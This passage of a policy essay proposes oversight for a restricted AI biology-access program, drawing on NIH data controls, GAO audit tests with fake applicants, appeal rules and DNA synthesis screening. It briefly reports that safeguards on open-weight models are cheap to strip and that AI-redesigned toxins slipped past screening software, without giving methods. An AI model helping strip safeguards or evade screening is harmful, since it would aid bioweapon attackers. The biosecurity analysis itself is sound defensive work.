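The NIH approves access to its main database of human genetic data for one year at a time. Scientists report their progress when they ask for a renewal, and they destroy the data when the project ends. A committee can therefore reconsider each project every year, but it relies heavily on what the scientists write. In 2009, a team retracted a paper because they had published results from NIH data before an embargo ended. The breach came to light because the team published the results, which an attacker would not do.

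The NIH has also changed its mind about what needs protection. Until 2008, anyone could see summary statistics from many of its genetic studies. Then Homer and colleagues showed that one could tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a pooled sample, and the NIH put the statistics behind access controls. It reopened most of them in 2018. Officials running an AI access program will also discover that some harmless-looking advice is dangerous and that some of the advice they blocked is in standard textbooks. If each restriction expired after a year unless reviewers renewed it, lifting the unnecessary ones wouldn't take a decade, as it did at the NIH.

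Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the scientist's conduct. In April 2025, the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from its controlled databases.

The NIH can't easily see what a scientist does with a downloaded copy of the genetic database, though it knows exactly which data it has handed over. Anthropic can't list in advance everything Mythos might reveal, but because it hosts the model, it can see how a scientist uses it. Renewals of AI grants should therefore rely less on progress reports and more on the logs. For the growth project, a reviewer could compare a random sample of sessions with the approved plan.

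When the project ends, the developer should close the accounts and the custodian should keep the logs for the agreed period. The NIH can demand that a university delete a file, but closing the accounts doesn't remove the laboratory's results or what its scientists have learned.

### Checking the companies and the government

A developer can follow its own procedures perfectly and still admit the wrong people. In 2007, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, invented a company and got a license for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days. An auditor could test the AI access programs the same way by submitting applications with invented projects and borrowed credentials.

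Such a test would give the first real evidence on the detection rate, although a small one would leave a wide margin of error. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 false applicants, the measured rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Auditors would have to repeat the test over several years and also try stolen accounts and false insiders.

The auditor also needs to be independent of those it audits. In 2017, GAO criticized the select-agent program because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture oversee laboratories in their own departments. A health department that used Mythos for its own research while reviewing other applications would have a similar conflict. An accounting firm that a developer chose and paid would have a financial conflict. GAO or an inspector general could audit the federal office, and the federal office could assign auditors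 to the companies.

Besides figures on who gets access, the program should publish the number of suspensions, how many the panel reversed, how long appeals took, and how many incidents laboratories reported late. A low number of incidents could mean that the program is safe or that incidents are going undetected, so the program should publish the results of the false applications alongside it.

The government's own decisions need the same scrutiny. In June, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organizations. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) quoted John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE, who complained that "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded". Sam Altman of OpenAI supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".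 Altman has an obvious commercial interest, but his company had just delayed a model's full launch at the government's request.

A federal reviewer who objects to an applicant in biology should have to sign a written objection stating which published criterion the applicant fails. An official phone call to the company should also count as an objection, and Congress should receive a yearly count of all objections, including those that led a company to change its decision. Otherwise officials could avoid review by letting the company sign the refusal. An appeal panel could read evidence kept secret from the applicant, and a court could review the panel's decision.

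### DNA screening and the rest of the defense

An access program covers only part of the path to an attack. Steph Guerra led a RAND study called *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that it recommends nine measures. In an interview with RAND, Guerra grouped the strategy into four kinds of defense:

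- managing access to dangerous information, through model safeguards and access programs
- keeping attackers from the materials they need, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA
- detecting misuse early
- responding fast and identifying the attacker, which may deter others from trying

Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but won't by themselves slow a sophisticated state program. For states, she puts more hope in early detection and the fear of being identified.

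DNA screening complements access controls because it works whichever model the attacker used. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions in *BioTIER*'s two restricted sets, and Guerra's team found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was cheap and easy. A vetting program can't affect people who use open-weight models. They may still have to order DNA, and IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* identifies ordering as the point in the chain where controls have the most leverage. It estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully.

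Screening has its own gaps. Suppliers have relied heavily on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, but AI tools can write a sequence that looks different and may do the same thing. In 2025, a Microsoft-led study in *Science* found that screening software missed many toxins and viral proteins redesigned this way. After the researchers helped improve the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Buyers could also bypass suppliers altogether by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories.

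The two systems would work better if they shared a little information. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends checking audit logs before DNA synthesis. When the vaccine laboratory ordered a viral gene, for example, it could give the supplier its grant number, and the supplier would ask the access office whether the grant covered that virus. The office would answer only yes or no, so the supplier would learn nothing else about the research. The supplier could then process an approved order faster, and would call the biosafety officer if the answer was no.

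CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats model safeguards and DNA screening as two critical choke points and argues that no single measure is enough. If Congress could pay for only one of them, DNA screening would probably protect more people, because it also covers attackers who never apply for an access grant. Screening would do much less to stop a member of the growth team who already has the virus in the laboratory and doesn't need to order DNA. Detecting that person would depend on the logs, the biosafety officer and coworkers in the lab.
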